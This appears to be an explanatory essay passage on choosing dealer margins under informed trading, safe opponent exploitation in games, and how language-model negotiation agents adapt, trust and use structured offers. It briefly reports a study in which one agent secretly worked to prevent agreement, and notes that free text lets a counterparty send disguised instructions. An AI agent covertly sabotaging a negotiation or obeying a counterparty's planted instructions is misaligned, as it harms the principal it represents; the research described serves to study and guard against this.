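The dealer's expected profit is highest when the margin *h* = 25/(1 − *m*), where *m* is the share of traders who are informed. If 10% are informed, the best margin is about $27.80. Out of 100 arrivals, the 10 informed traders cost the dealer $222 in total, while 40 of the 90 uninformed traders accept and bring in $1,111. That leaves a profit of $889, or about $8.90 per arrival.

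The table shows the average profit per arrival at three margins, each the best for one of the three informed shares.

| Margin (*h*) | 10% informed | 30% informed | 50% informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $27.80 | $8.90 | $2.00 | −$4.90 |
| $35.70 | $7.80 | $2.90 | −$2.00 |
| $50.00 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A margin of $50 means buying at nothing and selling at $100, which amounts to refusing to trade.

If the true informed share is 10%, a dealer that prepares for 30% gives up only about $1.10 per arrival. It makes 26 trades with uninformed traders per 100 arrivals instead of 40, but earns more on each and loses less to informed traders. A dealer that refuses to trade gives up $8.90, the largest cost in the table, although its accounts will never show a loss. If half the traders are informed, a dealer that prepared for 10% loses $4.90 per arrival.

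Moderate caution would cost more if the dealer had competitors, because uninformed traders could go to a rival with a narrower spread.

### Choosing a margin under uncertainty

The dealer probably doesn't know the informed share, since even 100 trades give only a rough estimate of it.

The dealer could follow the maximin rule and pick the choice with the best worst case. The worst results for the three margins are a loss of $4.90, a loss of $2.00 and zero, so under this rule the dealer would refuse to trade. The rule ignores how likely each case is. If there were a 90% chance that the informed share was 10% and a 10% chance that it was 50%, a margin of $27.80 would earn $7.50 per arrival on average, but a dealer following maximin would still refuse.

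The minimax-regret rule instead measures how far each choice falls short of the best choice at each possible informed share. This shortfall is the regret, and the rule picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest.

| Margin (*h*) | Regret at 10% | Regret at 30% | Regret at 50% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $27.80 | $0 | $0.90 | $4.90 | $4.90 |
| $35.70 | $1.10 | $0 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
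| $50.00 | $8.90 | $2.90 | $0 | $8.90 |

Of these three margins, the rule picks $35.70. A dealer that can choose any margin should pick about $37.30, which keeps regret to $1.60 or less for any informed share between 10% and 50%.

The minimax-regret choice depends on which cases the dealer considers. If the dealer also considered the case where 90% of traders are informed, it could lose $11.80 with a margin of $35.70, and refusing to trade would become the minimax-regret choice among the three.

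A dealer that can assign rough probabilities to the cases doesn't need either rule. Its profit falls linearly as the informed share rises, so it can use its average estimate of that share in the formula for the best margin. It should refuse to trade only if that average is 50% or more. Maximin makes more sense if the worst loss would ruin the principal, but a cap on trade size can usually prevent such a loss.

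### Playing safe or adapting to the opponent

An agent that meets the same counterparty repeatedly can learn how it behaves and try to exploit that behaviour. This is risky because the counterparty may change its behaviour, or may only have been pretending to be weak.

Researchers have mostly studied this problem in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In these games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average result, called the value of the game, against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move a third of the time averages zero whatever the opponent does. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) gives the example of an opponent who has played rock a thousand times in a row. With $1 at stake, always playing paper gains $1 a round while the opponent keeps playing rock and loses $1 a round if the opponent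 switches to scissors.

Ganzfried and Sandholm showed in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015) that an agent can sometimes exploit an opponent without giving up the guarantee. They had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023). The agent risks only what it has already gained from the opponent's "gifts", which are moves that do worse than necessary against equilibrium play.

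Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move averages zero against random play, even rock a thousand times in a row. But suppose there were a fourth move that always lost $1. If the opponent played it once, the agent would be $1 ahead of the value of the game. The agent could then risk that $1 by playing paper for one round and still be sure of averaging at least zero overall.

Lucky wins don't count as gifts, so an agent that risks its profits from a few lucky trades because it thinks it can afford to lose them has no such guarantee.

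Ganzfried and Sandholm's methods need an exact equilibrium, which is impractical to calculate for large games. Jeary and Turrini adapted them for an agent that has only an approximate equilibrium. The adapted methods guarantee the agent at least the worst-case result of its starting strategy.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, give the agent a fixed risk budget, so it doesn't have to wait for its opponent to make mistakes before taking risks. Before the agent uses a new strategy, a program calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against it on average, and rejects the strategy if that amount exceeds the budget. The calculation doesn't rely on the agent's beliefs about its opponent, so a mistaken belief can reduce the agent's gains but can't push its expected loss above the budget. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*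 (2026) applies the same kind of limit to moves that an agent makes only to learn about its opponent.

In Leduc hold'em, a simplified form of poker, Li and Huang's method gained 6.2 times as much as a stricter rule that waited for clearer evidence of an opponent's weakness. Against one opponent, a compromise between equilibrium play and full exploitation captured 46% of the available gain with 6% of the risk. But the method's loss budget of 0.15 chips applied to each hand separately, so an opponent who countered perfectly could win 120 chips on average over 800 hands. An agent that uses this method also needs a cap on its total loss.

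Unlike in poker, both sides can gain from a negotiation, and a strategy designed for the worst-case opponent may miss much of that gain. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in two negotiation games, for any fixed strategy there is some opponent against which it gets only a tiny fraction of what was possible.

The proof allows for strange opponents, such as a seller who gives a discount only to buyers who use a particular phrase, so it doesn't show that a fixed strategy does badly against ordinary opponents. But the researchers tried seven prompts, including "cunning," "desperate" and "tit-for-tat," and found that the best one depended on the opponent.

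The models rarely adapted without help. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times with a record of their earlier talks, their results were usually no better in the last five negotiations than in the first five.

In Liu and colleagues' method, the agent drafts five possible replies before each message. It simulates the rest of the negotiation after each reply, with a second model that has read the earlier negotiations playing the opponent, and sends the reply with the best simulated result. The method raised the average profits of Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 as buyers and as sellers. As a buyer, Qwen3 gained more than three times as much as Claude Sonnet 4, whose improvements were small relative to the uncertainty in the results. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may adapt better on their own.

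When it is unclear how the opponent would respond, the second model is instructed to assume a response that favours the agent. This encourages the agent to try more ambitious offers, which is reasonable if a failed attempt loses one deal out of 20. A similarly favourable assumption about quality would be dangerous. If a dealer accepts $2,100 and the café's agent is too optimistic about why, it may buy a faulty machine.

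An agent can therefore adapt freely when only private values are hidden, as long as an outside program enforces its reservation price. The worst outcome is a missed deal, which no strategy can rule out because the other side can always refuse. If the counterparty may know more about the item's quality, the agent can lose money by guessing wrong, so it also needs the caps on trade size and total loss.

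Adapting also means learning whom to trust. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents negotiate repeatedly while one member secretly tried to prevent agreement. Keeping explicit estimates of each member's trustworthiness could improve the results, but this depended on how the agents formed and used the estimates.

### Restricting agents to structured offers

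A principal can also restrict its agent to structured offers, which state the price, quantity and other terms in fixed fields. If the agents can't exchange any other text, the counterparty can't send persuasive messages or disguised instructions, and the agent is less likely to reveal its limit. Fixed fields also make the terms easier for a program to check.

Albayaydh and Zhao's results give some support for structured messages. Pairs of agents divided 100 units each of two goods, and each agent valued one good twice as much as the other. With free-form messages, the larger Llama model reached a deal in 28 of 30 negotiations and the smaller one in 27. The researchers read the smaller model's three failures and found that two were agreements their software had missed. In one, an agent had stated the agreed division but never written the word "ACCEPT."

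With structured messages, every negotiation ended in a deal. An improvement of one or two deals in 30 could be chance, but the missed agreements show that structure helps both sides tell whether they have a contract.

Structure had less effect on the quality of the deals. Splitting both goods evenly achieves 75% of the highest possible total value. The smaller model's deals averaged 75% without structure and 76% with it, while the larger model's rose from 76% to 84%. When the researchers added a program that checked each message against the rules, the smaller model's average rose to 78% and its results varied about half as much. Part of that drop in variation reversed an increase that structure alone had caused.

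Liang and Xu, however, found that agents did worse on average without text messages. They ran 2,160 negotiations with text and another 2,160 in which the same nine models could only exchange numbers and accept or reject offers. Without text, the agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the share of the possible surplus that the agents achieved fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. The best models were hardly affected, but the weakest class fell from 91.0% to 87.7%.

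For some models, removing text also shifted gains between buyers and sellers. When GPT-5-mini bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's share rose from 42% to 51%. With Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, sellers gained at the buyers' expense. Five of the nine models showed no clear change. A principal therefore can't assume that removing text will favour its side.

Albayaydh and Zhao introduced fixed fields where there had been none, whereas Liang and Xu kept formal offers throughout and removed only the accompanying messages. Because the two studies tested different changes, their results are compatible with a mixed design, in which only the fixed fields are binding and the agents can still explain their offers in text. With an unfamiliar counterparty, a principal might reasonably leave out the text and accept a few more failed negotiations.

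Fixed fields also make it easier to limit how long a negotiation lasts. Liang and Xu recommend a cap on the number of rounds, a rule for escalating stalled negotiations and a final-offer procedure for urgent contracts.
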